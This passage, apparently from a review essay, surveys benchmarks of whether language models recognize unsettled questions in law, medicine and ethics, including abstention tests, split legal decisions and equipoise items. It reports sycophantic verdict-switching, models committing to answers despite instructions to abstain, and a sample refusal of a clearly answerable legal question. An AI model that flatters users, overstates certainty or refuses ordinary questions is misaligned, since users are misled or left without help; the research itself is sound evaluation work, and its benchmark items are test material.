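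For many of the Reddit dilemmas, there is no obvious group of experts to consult, and a divided vote may be the best evidence available. But it matters how people voted, and Sauter and Schirmer told their participants to go with their gut feeling. When they added vivid descriptions of suffering to a dilemma without changing the available actions or the outcomes, the share of people who chose to break the moral rule rose by about 10 points on average. Votes on the same choice could therefore be evenly divided or fairly one-sided depending on how the dilemma was written.

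Some of the dissenters may also have made a mistake. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, assume that a text either does or doesn't express a given moral value, and treat disagreement between annotators as error. They estimate that people missed 53% of the moral values present in the texts and language models missed 19%. If that is right, annotators may disagree only because some of them overlooked a value. Other researchers would count the same disagreement as a legitimate difference in interpretation, and the votes alone don't show which it is, as with Fischman's judges.

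Rewriting the rule can help show whether disagreement comes from gaps in the instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues gave one of their tasks clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement between the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the original disagreement had come from such gaps. The researchers had the authority to fill them, but nobody has the same authority to settle a question like whether to pay for a brother's degree.

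A better test of recognition would collect independent judgments from the public and relevant experts, and include questions on which only one group is divided. The researcher would ask the model to predict each group's split separately. For the question about the landlord's deposit, the model should predict that the public is divided and that lawyers are not, then answer without flagging the question as unsettled.

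## Tests on disputed legal questions

Judges publish their disagreements, so researchers can find legal questions that divide experts without running a survey. Lawyers treat a dissent as one sign that a question is unsettled. Another is a conflict between appeal courts, which can leave a federal statute with different meanings in different parts of the United States until the Supreme Court resolves the conflict. A question can also be one of first impression, meaning that no court whose rulings bind the judge has decided it. An example is whether a ban on vehicles in a park applies to a toy car.

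New legal issues and disagreement among judges don't always appear together. Each year the European Court of Human Rights lists its key cases, which often raise new legal issues. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu and colleagues (2024) expected judges to disagree more in these cases but found that they disagreed slightly less. The court may prefer to list cases on which its judges agree.

A direct test would give a model a legal question and ask whether appeal courts conflict on it, or whether any court has decided it. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but researchers have tested related skills. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) found that models did worse on older cases than on modern ones. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) used 239 citations to test whether models can classify the ways later courts treat a precedent negatively.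 A model would need these skills to notice a conflict between courts, but when the highest court has cleanly overruled a precedent, the law is settled.

Most of the evidence that bears on recognition uses dissents, despite Fischman's warning that dissent rates don't reveal how many cases are easy.

### A classifier and the votes of European judges

Xu and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they included unanimous votes as well as split ones. They trained a classifier based on LegalBERT, a small language model, to predict from the facts of a case whether the European court found a violation. It scored 69 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure for the test set's 1,463 unanimous votes and 54 for its 112 split votes.

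The team also measured how much reading the facts helped the classifier predict each outcome. The average was 0.77 for unanimous votes and −0.12 for split votes, so the facts didn't help with split votes on average. The measure separates the two groups, but calculating it requires the court's ruling, so it can't be used on undecided cases. Among split votes, it had almost no correlation with how divided the judges were, but this is a weak test because most splits in seven-judge cases came from a single dissenter.

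A confidence score would be more useful, since a model can produce one before the ruling. The gap between the classifier's probability of a violation and the share of judges who found one averaged 25 percentage points for unanimous votes and 41 for split votes. Training the classifier on the judges' vote shares barely changed these gaps. A standard correction for overconfidence reduced the gap for split votes to 28 points but raised it to 37 for unanimous ones. The correction made the classifier less confident across both kinds of case, so a test using only split votes would wrongly show an overall improvement.

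LegalBERT is far weaker than current language models, which may do better.

### Changing verdicts on 500 split decisions

For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) made questions from 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals, each with one dissenting judge. They left out very short opinions, whose outcomes tend to depend on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are hard to summarize. They also left out lawsuits based on state law, because it varies from state to state.

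OpenAI's o1 model then condensed each decision into five paragraphs, three giving the facts and two giving the strongest arguments for each side. Its instructions were to present both sides with equal strength, change the names and not hint at who had won. Each question ends by asking which party should win.

Three models answered every question 20 times, with identical text each time and the temperature set to zero, where a model should always pick its most probable next word. Even so, Claude 3.5 changed its verdict at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The o1 model, whose temperature users couldn't lower, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it answered.

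One possible test is to treat a question as unsettled when a model changes its verdict. If a dissent makes a question unsettled, all 500 questions are unsettled, and this test would miss 89% of them with Claude 3.5, 57% with GPT-4o and 50% with Gemini 1.5. The test's false-positive rate is unknown because the set contains no settled questions.

Some of the instability probably has little to do with law. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that small numerical differences between servers may cause it. Such differences matter only when two possible next words are almost tied, but in a long analysis those words may begin different phrasings of an early sentence, which then lead to different arguments. Each model also tended to change its verdict on different questions from the others. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Perfect overlap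 would be unlikely because judges had divided on every question, but most of the instability seems specific to each model.

A changed verdict can still be a sign that a question is open. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight each argument received. In one case, the answer depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models found that it did in some runs but not in others. It makes sense to consult a lawyer when the verdict changes, but a steady verdict isn't reassuring either. Claude 3.5 was by far the steadiest of the three models, yet it agreed with the court's majority only 53% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o.

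A random verdict is also a poor way to handle an unsettled legal question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme give the example of James Shull, a judge the Virginia Supreme Court removed after he decided a difficult custody dispute by tossing a coin.

The obvious next step is to put unanimous decisions through the same process to see whether models change their verdicts less often on those. Two equally strong paragraphs of argument suggest a real dispute, so the settled questions should also come with the best available case for the losing side.

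### Opposing arguments

A model that gives the same verdict on 20 identical prompts may still change it after reading an opposing argument. Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 split decisions. Five came from the set of 500, and the other ten came from England and Wales and from Ireland. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides of each case. Other models, in 20 configurations, acted as judges. A judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, then named the winner.

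The stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge, compared with the 50% expected if the quality of the advocate made no difference. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Suttle and Lillis also prompted the models repeatedly with only the facts and the legal issue, leaving out the arguments. The configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave their usual verdict 89% to 97% of the time. Repeating the prompt would therefore have given little indication that appeal judges had disagreed on these cases. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the verdict of the same models in 11% to 18% of trials, and that of GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning in 58%.

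Across the various arguments, the leading models also significantly favoured one party in roughly three-quarters or more of the 15 cases. Those preferences matched the winning side only about half the time or less. With so few cases the evidence is rough, but it suggests that a model can lean firmly one way on a question that divides judges, even if it has no special insight into how a court would rule.

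Suttle and Lillis expect competent decision-makers to answer easy questions the same way whatever the advocates say. If models did so, a tester could flag a question as unsettled whenever a good opposing argument changed the model's verdict. This is similar to checking whether a moral verdict stays the same when values are weighted differently. But the study included no easy cases, so nobody knows how often the method would wrongly flag settled law.

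The results also depend heavily on whether the model sees its earlier verdict. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 had decided a case from the facts alone, Suttle and Lillis showed it an argument for the other side. In the configuration with less reasoning, it switched sides in 18% of trials when the prompt left out its earlier verdict and in 66% when the conversation included it. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 switched less often when the conversation included its earlier verdict. A model that gives way to a user's objection will probably do so on some settled questions too, so the test without the earlier verdict looks like the better way to flag unsettled ones.

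### Changes of wording

The questions in the set of 500 are about who should win a whole case, but many legal disputes depend on a single word. A US appeals court had to decide whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered damages for a child's injury on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. One of the judges consulted chatbots about the word "landscaping".

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes of this kind, asking each question in nine ways without changing the facts. Some versions only changed "yes or no" to "no or yes" or reordered the lettered options, while others asked whether the model disagreed that the policy did not cover the person.

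In all but nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute, the model gave different answers to different wordings. Flagging a dispute as unsettled whenever rewording changed the answer would therefore be nearly useless. Even for GPT-4, the most consistent model, this method would have flagged 133 of the 138 disputes, including nearly all of those that readers found clear.

Much of this inconsistency may come from the models' trouble with negation and unusual formats. Four of the nine wordings produced about two-thirds of the minority answers, and three of those four involved disagreement or negation. Without those four, models always gave the same answer in about a third of the combinations. The models were also old, non-reasoning models that were prompted to answer immediately in one word. Current models would probably be more consistent, though the effect of argument order suggests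 that the problem hasn't disappeared.

Some models' probabilities contained information about human disagreement. About 30 people had judged each dispute. With the prompt wording that worked best for GPT-4, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in the share of people who thought the policy applied. The figure was 52% for the largest Llama model and at most 27% for the others. However, with one of the other wordings, that Llama model's probabilities fell as more people thought the policy applied. Anyone using such probabilities to flag disputed questions would first need to settle on one wording and check its results against human judgments.

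Nakamura and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they reworded instructions for classifying political texts. For most models, answers varied more on the texts that people disagreed about. The choice of rewordings may explain why the results differ, because rewordings that make a model's answers vary widely on all cases will hide any extra variation on disputed ones.

### When models find an opinion hard to classify

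Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, gave models an explicit way to express doubt. They took 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Three annotators with legal training answered 14 questions about each opinion's approach to law. One question asks whether the opinion interprets law mainly by its text or by its purpose. The options are the two opposing approaches and "Unknown/Hard to Say".

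Pairs of annotators agreed on 69% of the answers. All ten models in the study chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when each annotator gave a different answer. For most of the models, the most common disagreement with an annotator was choosing this option when the annotator picked a side.

This is some of the best evidence that current models hesitate where legally trained people disagree, because the same prompt covered clear and disputed items. But classifying judicial opinions is very different from judging whether the law is settled. An opinion can take a clearly textual approach to a question that split the court five to four, and a unanimous court may write an opinion whose philosophy is hard to identify.

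Some of the increase may also come from opinions that barely touch on the topic. With three options, if three annotators all give different answers, one must have chosen "Unknown/Hard to Say" because they thought that the opinion didn't clearly lean either way. Models were instructed to choose this option when an opinion contained no relevant evidence. A cleaner comparison would use only items on which two annotators chose one approach and the third chose its opposite.

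Another part of the study shows why a recognition test shouldn't rely on famous cases. Zheng and colleagues asked the models to predict how an unnamed justice had answered the main question in each case. Given only the facts and the question, the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time on average. Zheng and colleagues think the models were mostly recalling the outcome. If a model remembers the ruling, it is hard to tell whether it would have recognized the question as open beforehand. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had changed the names in their appeals cases for this reason, and their models agreed with the courts only 46% to 54% of the time.

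### When the right authority is missing

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Legal Fictions* that the models of the time often had little awareness of their own legal errors. Models have improved since then, but false citations continue. By October 2026, a public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support.

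*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tests whether models notice when the authority they need isn't available. It uses CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from US court opinions. In each excerpt, a judge cites an earlier case and summarizes its holding, the legal point the earlier court decided. The test hides the summary and offers five candidate holdings.

Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five holdings was correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, he also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. The other 3,644 items kept their correct holding, so the test measures both kinds of error: choosing a holding when none is correct, which corresponds to a miss, and abstaining when one is correct, which corresponds to a false flag.

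He compared six generative language models with four decision models, which build on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The company TypeSafe trained the first decision model, Jev, to give calibrated probabilities and released it in September 2026.

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
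| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.78 |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 0.86 |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% | – |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% | – |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% | – |
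| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% | – |

Jev made the fewest wrong choices, but it abstained on about a quarter of the items it could have answered. AUROC measures how well a decision model's probability for "none" separates answerable items from those with a missing holding, across all cut-offs. Pplx-decider scored better than Jev on this measure, even though it made nearly twice as many wrong choices at its own cut-off. A user could lower pplx-decider's cut-off to identify more of the items with missing holdings.

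The generative models could not be adjusted this way in this test, because they returned only an answer. Gemini still did slightly better than any decision model at the same rate of unnecessary abstention. It recognized 62% of the items without a correct holding, compared with 58% for pplx-decider with its cut-off set to match that rate. Most of the generative models were small or inexpensive, and those with a reasoning setting ran at the lowest level above none, so the table may understate what the strongest models can do.

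Demir also tried an **agreement gate**, which accepts an answer only when a generative model and a decision model choose the same option, and sends everything else to a person. On its own, Gemini cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of items. Requiring pplx-decider to agree reduced this to 9.4% and added about 1% to the cost. But it also raised the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list, from 3.0% to 12.7%.

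That is roughly one extra unnecessary review for each wrong citation avoided, which is worthwhile if a wrong citation can lead to court sanctions. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models is to send more than half of the items to a person, which brings wrong citations down to about 2% or less. Nobody has measured how much worse a wrong citation actually is in legal research, and the answer presumably varies by user.

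Some law firms can't send client documents to an outside company, so Demir also trained a small model that runs on a firm's own hardware. He used distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another's outputs. He trained Qwen3-8B on Jev's probabilities for 10,000 items, without the correct answers, in about 90 minutes on a single workstation GPU. Before distillation, Qwen3-8B chose a holding in 22% of the items where none was right, a lower rate than any model in the table, but only because it also abstained on 58% of the items that had a correct holding. Afterwards, it chose a holding in 31% of the items where none was right and abstained on 25% of those that had a correct one. Both figures were close to Jev's, and its probabilities were well calibrated.

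Training the same small model on the correct answers instead gave an AUROC of 0.89, as good as the best decision model. The small model could evidently learn to separate the two kinds of item when it had reliable labels, but such labels are scarce for unsettled law.

In Demir's test, the right holding is missing from the list, but that doesn't make the law unsettled. The earlier court decided the point, and someone with access to a law library could find the holding. When appeal courts conflict, the list might contain a real holding from each side. A model could correctly and confidently pick the one the judge cited without detecting that another court had held the opposite. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) examines a third problem, missing facts, in AI systems that decide unemployment insurance claims.

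### Grading answers by their legal support

A test of unsettled law needs a way to grade an answer that correctly reports a conflict. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose doing this by grading each important legal claim on its warrant, meaning whether a suitable authority supports it. The authority must exist, apply in the relevant jurisdiction, be current, have the status the answer gives it, and support the specific claim.

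Suppose someone who lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites the rule that sets a 30-day limit. The rule is real and concerns appeals, but a different provision gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Catching this error requires checking whether the cited rule supports the answer, not just whether it exists.

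One proposed label, "unsettled", applies to claims on which valid authorities conflict or no controlling authority resolves the issue. It covers both conflicts between appeal courts and questions of first impression. A model would earn credit for identifying the conflict and lose credit for presenting one side's argument as settled law. Annotators would record their disagreements on such questions instead of forcing a single answer.

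Taranukhin and Shwartz score the type of response separately. A model can answer, narrow its answer, ask for a fact, warn the user, correct a false premise or abstain, and a good reply may combine several of these. The separate score matters because a model can avoid every false claim by refusing to say anything useful.

One of their examples illustrates a false flag. A user asks whether the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* still controls constitutional challenges to abortion restrictions in 2026. One sample reply refuses: "Constitutional law is controversial, so I cannot summarize it." The statement is true, so it passes the check for legal support. But the refusal fails as a response because the question has a clear answer. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs*, and the test no longer applies under the federal constitution. People still disagree deeply about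 abortion and about whether *Dobbs* was right, so a model that flags questions by how heated their subject is would wrongly flag this one.

The proposal hasn't yet produced evidence about models. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six prompts and three sample replies to each by hand, to check whether people could apply the labels. Only one prompt comes close to testing unsettled law, with the question of whether a court must dismiss a bankruptcy appeal that missed its deadline. The model answer is that this depends on the governing statute and on what the appeals court in that region has held. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first benchmark of 250 prompts would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work, plus setup time.

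Their design could be used to test directly whether models recognize unsettled law, which no existing legal test does. They recommend pairing each prompt with a close variant, such as the same question in another jurisdiction, and saving the sources as they stood on a given date. A tester could ask about a federal statute once for a region whose appeals court has interpreted it, and once for a region where no binding court has and courts elsewhere disagree. The topic and wording would otherwise be the same. A model that recognizes unsettled law should state the rule for the first region and report the conflict for the second.

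## Tests on medical questions without a settled answer

A small part of AusClinBench, the Australian test that Epstein published in October 2026, appears to be the most direct test so far in any profession of whether models recognize that a question has no settled answer.

### Five questions without a recommendation

The test includes five immunisation questions on which the Australian guideline gives no directive. Across 28 models, 115 of 140 answers (82%) gave a directive anyway. The instructions told the models to abstain when the current rules didn't let them answer, so a lack of permission to abstain doesn't explain the high error rate.

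Each question without a settled answer was paired with one that has a settled answer, and the models handled both correctly in only 23 of 140 pairs (16%). A model that always abstained or always answered would get no pairs right.

A model that tossed a coin to decide whether to abstain could get up to 25% of the pairs right, more than the real models did. It would also decline to answer half of the settled questions, so the pair score alone doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. Other results from the same test show that nearly all of the real models' errors on the pairs were misses or ordinary mistakes about the settled question, rather than false flags. Of the 25 answers that gave no directive, 23 came from models that also got the settled question in the pair right. On the rest of the test, where every question has an answer, the models declined only about 3% of the time on average.

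Five questions are too few to support much more than this. The totals would look almost the same if nearly every model had recognized one of the five as unsettled and none had recognized the other four. For this reason, Epstein gives only pooled figures and doesn't rank the models.

The labels are also one general practitioner's reading of the guideline, and the independent review he plans hasn't happened yet. He had labelled another immunisation question as equipoise when the first models were tested, then relabelled it as settled. Nine of those models had given the answer now marked correct, which would have counted as wrong under the old label. An automatic check confirms that every source still contains the sentence supporting its answer, but it missed the outdated rheumatic fever answer, presumably because the text of the 2017 article hadn't changed. An equipoise label would go out of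 date undetected in the same way if a committee published a recommendation elsewhere.

It is also unclear how much of the 82% is a failure of recognition. The models were answering from memory, and a model that can't recall what the guideline says about a vaccine can't recognize that the guideline makes no recommendation. It might then give another country's recommendation instead. Of the wrong answers that models gave across the test in July, Epstein could classify 153, and 22% of those stated another country's rule. When models were given the relevant text, every one got at least 90% of the settled questions right. If the text also stopped them from inventing directives, the problem would be mostly ignorance of the guideline, and looking it up would fix it.

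### Gaps and conflicts in the guidelines

Hospital doctors often face decisions that no guideline fully covers. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) presents four short cases of this kind, on which doctors' practice varies. In one, a man with heart failure has a haemoglobin level of 6.9, just under the common transfusion threshold of 7, but the extra fluid from a transfusion could strain his heart. In another, a woman who takes a blood thinner to prevent strokes has just been treated for a bleeding ulcer, and her doctors must decide whether she should restart the drug before going home.

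Six models answered each of four cases five times in spring 2025. The models' most frequent recommendations split 4–2 on the transfusion case, 3–3 on both the blood thinner case and a third case, and 5–1 on the last. In 12 of the 24 combinations of model and case, the model changed its recommendation at least once.

No model's answers explicitly identified the cases as uncertain. Some of the wording was tentative ("I might hold off"), and the general-purpose models' answers usually weighed risks against benefits, but Landon and colleagues didn't measure hedging. OpenEvidence, a product trained on biomedical literature, gave the most concise directives, and its recommendations never changed. The closest thing to recognition was a comment in Grok 3's output that one patient had a higher stroke risk than the people in the trial behind the usual advice, which is a reason the trial might not apply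 to that patient. The study included no settled cases for comparison, so it can't show whether the models were more tentative than usual.

Guidelines can also contradict each other. For a patient with arthritis and kidney disease, one guideline may recommend an anti-inflammatory drug and another may warn against it. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) compares a purpose-built system with three general models that could retrieve guideline text. GPT-5 scored 0.298 out of 1 at detecting conflicts on the F1 measure, which combines the share of real conflicts found with the share of reported conflicts that are real. The general models did better at spotting redundant recommendations (0.50 to 0.62), but they tended to label contradictory pairs as merely related or neutral.

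A model that misses the contradiction will probably present one guideline's advice as settled. But a contradiction doesn't show that the question is open, since the warning about the kidneys may clearly take priority.

A third approach is to ask models how strong the evidence is. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, had open models grade the evidence behind clinical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. The typical model chose the right grade 22% of the time, slightly less than random guessing. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity got 47% right. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about evidence strength that their answers don't reflect.

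That conclusion needs some qualification because almost half of the test claims were graded "low", so a classifier that always answered "low" would have been right 49% of the time. The internal signal ranked claims better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.72, but a classifier that used only the wording of the claims reached 0.79. The signal's performance also fell to about chance on a grading system that its classifier hadn't trained on. Each model saw only a single sentence without the trial behind it, and a doctor given the same information might have struggled too.

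Weak evidence is also different from equipoise. The US Preventive Services Task Force grades a service D if it recommends against the service and I if the evidence is insufficient to recommend for or against it. Tayebi Arasteh put both grades in the "very low" category, although only an I marks an open question. The I grades alone would be a good source of labels for a larger version of Epstein's test.

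### Ethical dilemmas in medicine

Asking doctors gives better evidence about which medical questions divide them. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 50 ethical dilemmas to 25 US physicians and 12 models. One dilemma is whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will or discharge them. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed. On 24 of the final 50, neither option got more than 70% of the physicians' votes.

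Each model answered every case ten times. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy was zero, so they gave the same recommendation all ten times on at least half of the cases. The physicians' median was 0.86, about what an 18–7 split would give. The models' answers also didn't vary more on the cases that divided physicians more (the average correlation was −0.005). This correlation is limited evidence, because a model that almost always repeats its answer has little variation to measure.

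When Chandak and colleagues then removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of the responses still recommended one of the two options. As with the kidney cases, this doesn't show that the models judged the questions to be settled, because the prompt asked them to advise a patient as an experienced physician and the cases made it hard to defer the decision.

The models' explanations usually covered both sides. Averaged over the two options, they mentioned 86% of the values that favoured each one, such as respect for the patient's wishes or the duty to prevent harm. This is weak evidence that the models recognized the questions as unsettled, because an explanation such as "Your wishes matter, but your safety comes first" mentions values on both sides and still sounds like a settled answer.

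Results were less favourable on *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a set of 3,600 questions from textbooks and published clinical cases. Most models gave technically correct information about the dilemmas but failed to point out the conflict between ethical principles. These models were older, which may fully explain the difference. But the cases in the physician study also state the patient's wishes and set out two opposing options, which makes the conflict hard to overlook. A user who asks a practical question may not include those details.

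Another way to test whether models recognize that a question is unsettled is to ask how confident they are. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, using 60 short dilemmas that each required a yes or no. Five models answered each dilemma three times.

| Model | Median stated confidence | Cases with the same answer all three times |
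|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.85 | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.95 | 90% |

Every model typically reported confidence of at least 0.70. The prompt defined 0.70 to 0.89 as "reasonably high" confidence and 0.50 to 0.69 as "uncertain". But pairs of models gave different answers about 21% of the time. Only Claude refused to answer, and only on one case.

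The two models with the lowest stated confidence were also the only two that never changed an answer. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but this is a reason not to treat either confidence or how often a model changes its answer as a measure of how contested a question is. Low confidence may also reflect a reasonable need for more facts, since the typical scenario was only 18 words long. Mitsuyama and colleagues set no reference answers and did not collect votes from a panel of clinicians. They rated 17 of the 60 cases as easy, and high confidence was probably appropriate for some of those.

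### When the right answer isn't on the list

Many more studies test whether a model declines to answer when the medicine is settled but the question can't be answered as posed. Some remove the correct answer from an exam question's options, and others remove facts that the answer depends on. A model also needs to be able to decline in equipoise, when experts are uncertain which treatment is better.

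Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) ran the broadest of these tests on recent models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. Premature closure is when a doctor settles on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. The researchers removed the correct option from half of 500 US exam questions (MedQA) and half of 490 African ones (AfriMed-QA), and told the models they could abstain. They also used 861 realistic health conversations from HealthBench and 191 adversarial queries that physicians wrote to draw out unsafe answers. In the table, the first number is the share of cases in which the model committed to an answer when it shouldn't have, and the second is that share after a safety prompt told it to hold back when unsure.

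| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% | 78% → 53% | 81% → 65% |
| AfriMed-QA | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% | 74% → 48% | 82% → 66% |
| HealthBench | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% | 45% → 38% | 25% → 19% |
| Adversarial | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% | 91% → 82% | 59% → 51% |

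On the exam questions, the safety prompt lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point for four of the models when the right answer was present. Grok 3 improved most but also lost more accuracy, so part of its gain came from abstaining more often on all questions.

The HealthBench averages look low partly because 250 of the conversations contained enough information for a direct answer. On the 181 that lacked important context but seemed low-risk, the models answered too soon 73% to 96% of the time. On the 180 that lacked context and might have been urgent, they did so 5% to 36% of the time. The models seem to have responded to signs of danger much more than to missing information. A vaccine question in equipoise usually contains no sign of danger, so models would probably answer it directly.

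Language models graded the HealthBench and adversarial replies. GPT-5.4 was the main judge and also had the lowest HealthBench rate, which raises some doubt about its grading, but Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with its judgments fairly well.

The wording of the option to decline also greatly affects how often models choose it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions from two exam collections and a set of difficult real cases, replacing the correct answer with an option to decline. On the real cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

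Guo and colleagues also offered "I don't know" alongside "None of the above". GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. On average, the 17 models chose it 5% to 9% of the time, depending on the question set, and chose wrong answers 52% to 71% of the time. Only four models shifted towards admitting uncertainty as one would expect, and several, including GPT-5.2 on the real cases, chose more wrong answers when "I don't know" was available.

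The "humility deficit" is the gap between a model's accuracy and its rate of declining to answer, and it reportedly grows with model size. Some of this growth follows from the definition, because larger models are more accurate and the gap would widen even if they declined equally often.

None of the three wordings would be right for a question in equipoise. "None of the above" rejects options that may both be reasonable, and "I don't know" describes the model's knowledge, when the accurate reply is that nobody has good enough evidence. A model that avoids both might still choose "The evidence does not favour either option", so a test of recognition should offer that option explicitly.

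*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark MedAbstain to separate the effect of offering an option to abstain from the effect of missing facts. Each exam question appears in four versions, with or without the option to abstain and with or without key details that GPT-4.1-mini chose to remove. The team measured uncertainty by conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers designed to include the correct one 90% of the time. A larger set means the model is less certain.

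Adding an option to abstain generally raised uncertainty much more than removing the facts did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference to abstention. Part of the effect may be mechanical, because the extra option is one more answer the set could include. Some questions may also have been answerable without the missing detail. Still, the result suggests that models respond more to the presence of an abstain option than to whether the question can be answered, which would lead them to flag some answerable questions as well as miss some unanswerable ones.

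*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme of these tests. Its benchmark, MedQAbstain, removes the correct answer from the options and adds "I abstain", which the prompt describes as a safety-critical choice with clinical consequences. Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and left only the answer options. A model that picks a treatment without seeing the question must be assuming that it has to pick something, because it can't be relying on a mistaken view of the medicine.

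### Confidence by specialty and type of question

A hospital could try to avoid this habit by ignoring what the model chooses and using a confidence score to decide which answers a doctor should check, but *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) shows that such a score can be reliable in one part of medicine and unreliable in another. The study tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties, sorted into six types such as diagnosis, treatment and procedures. Every question had one correct answer, so the results apply to errors and not to questions without a settled answer.

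The best overall method asked each question ten times and measured the spread of the answers. The team compared each model's accuracy, calibration and AUROC, which here is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Models often ranked differently on the three measures. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, answered only about 51% of obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly and was among the worst calibrated, but it had the highest AUROC. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B (89% against 85%) but less well calibrated.

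Questions about procedures and operations were particularly hard. The biomedical model OpenBioLLM-70B had the highest accuracy on them, at 72%, but the worst calibration and AUROC of the models compared. On speech and language pathology, no model got more than 35% right, where guessing would get 25%.

A cut-off that works for cardiology may therefore send too few surgical questions to a doctor. A score meant to pick out unsettled questions would have the same problem, probably a worse one, because guidelines cover some specialties far more thoroughly than others, so the share of open questions must vary too. Epstein's five equipoise questions all concern immunisation, so they can't show how that share differs between specialties.

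### Do missing-option failures predict failures in equipoise?

A single cause could plausibly explain why models choose a wrong option when the right one is missing and why they recommend a vaccine schedule when the guideline has none. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence in a diagnosis from its decision whether to answer, and points out that a model with low confidence may answer anyway because its training favours responsiveness. Models also answered at similar rates when explicitly allowed to abstain, committing on about 70% of the altered exam questions in the study by Handler and colleagues and on 82% of the equipoise questions.

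But the two tasks require different knowledge. Rejecting four wrong options requires working out what is wrong with each, while recognizing equipoise requires knowing the state of the evidence. A guideline may state that the evidence is insufficient, and a model trained on that text can repeat the statement like any other fact. This may be why the models in AbstentionBench did fairly well on known unknowns.

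Choosing an option when the best one is missing is not always a serious mistake. The real cases in *CLEAR* are about what the doctor should do next, and the second-best step may be quite reasonable. Some of the adversarial queries test something else. In one, the model is told to write notes sending home a child with clear signs of appendicitis. That question has a settled answer, and the model needs to resist the instruction.

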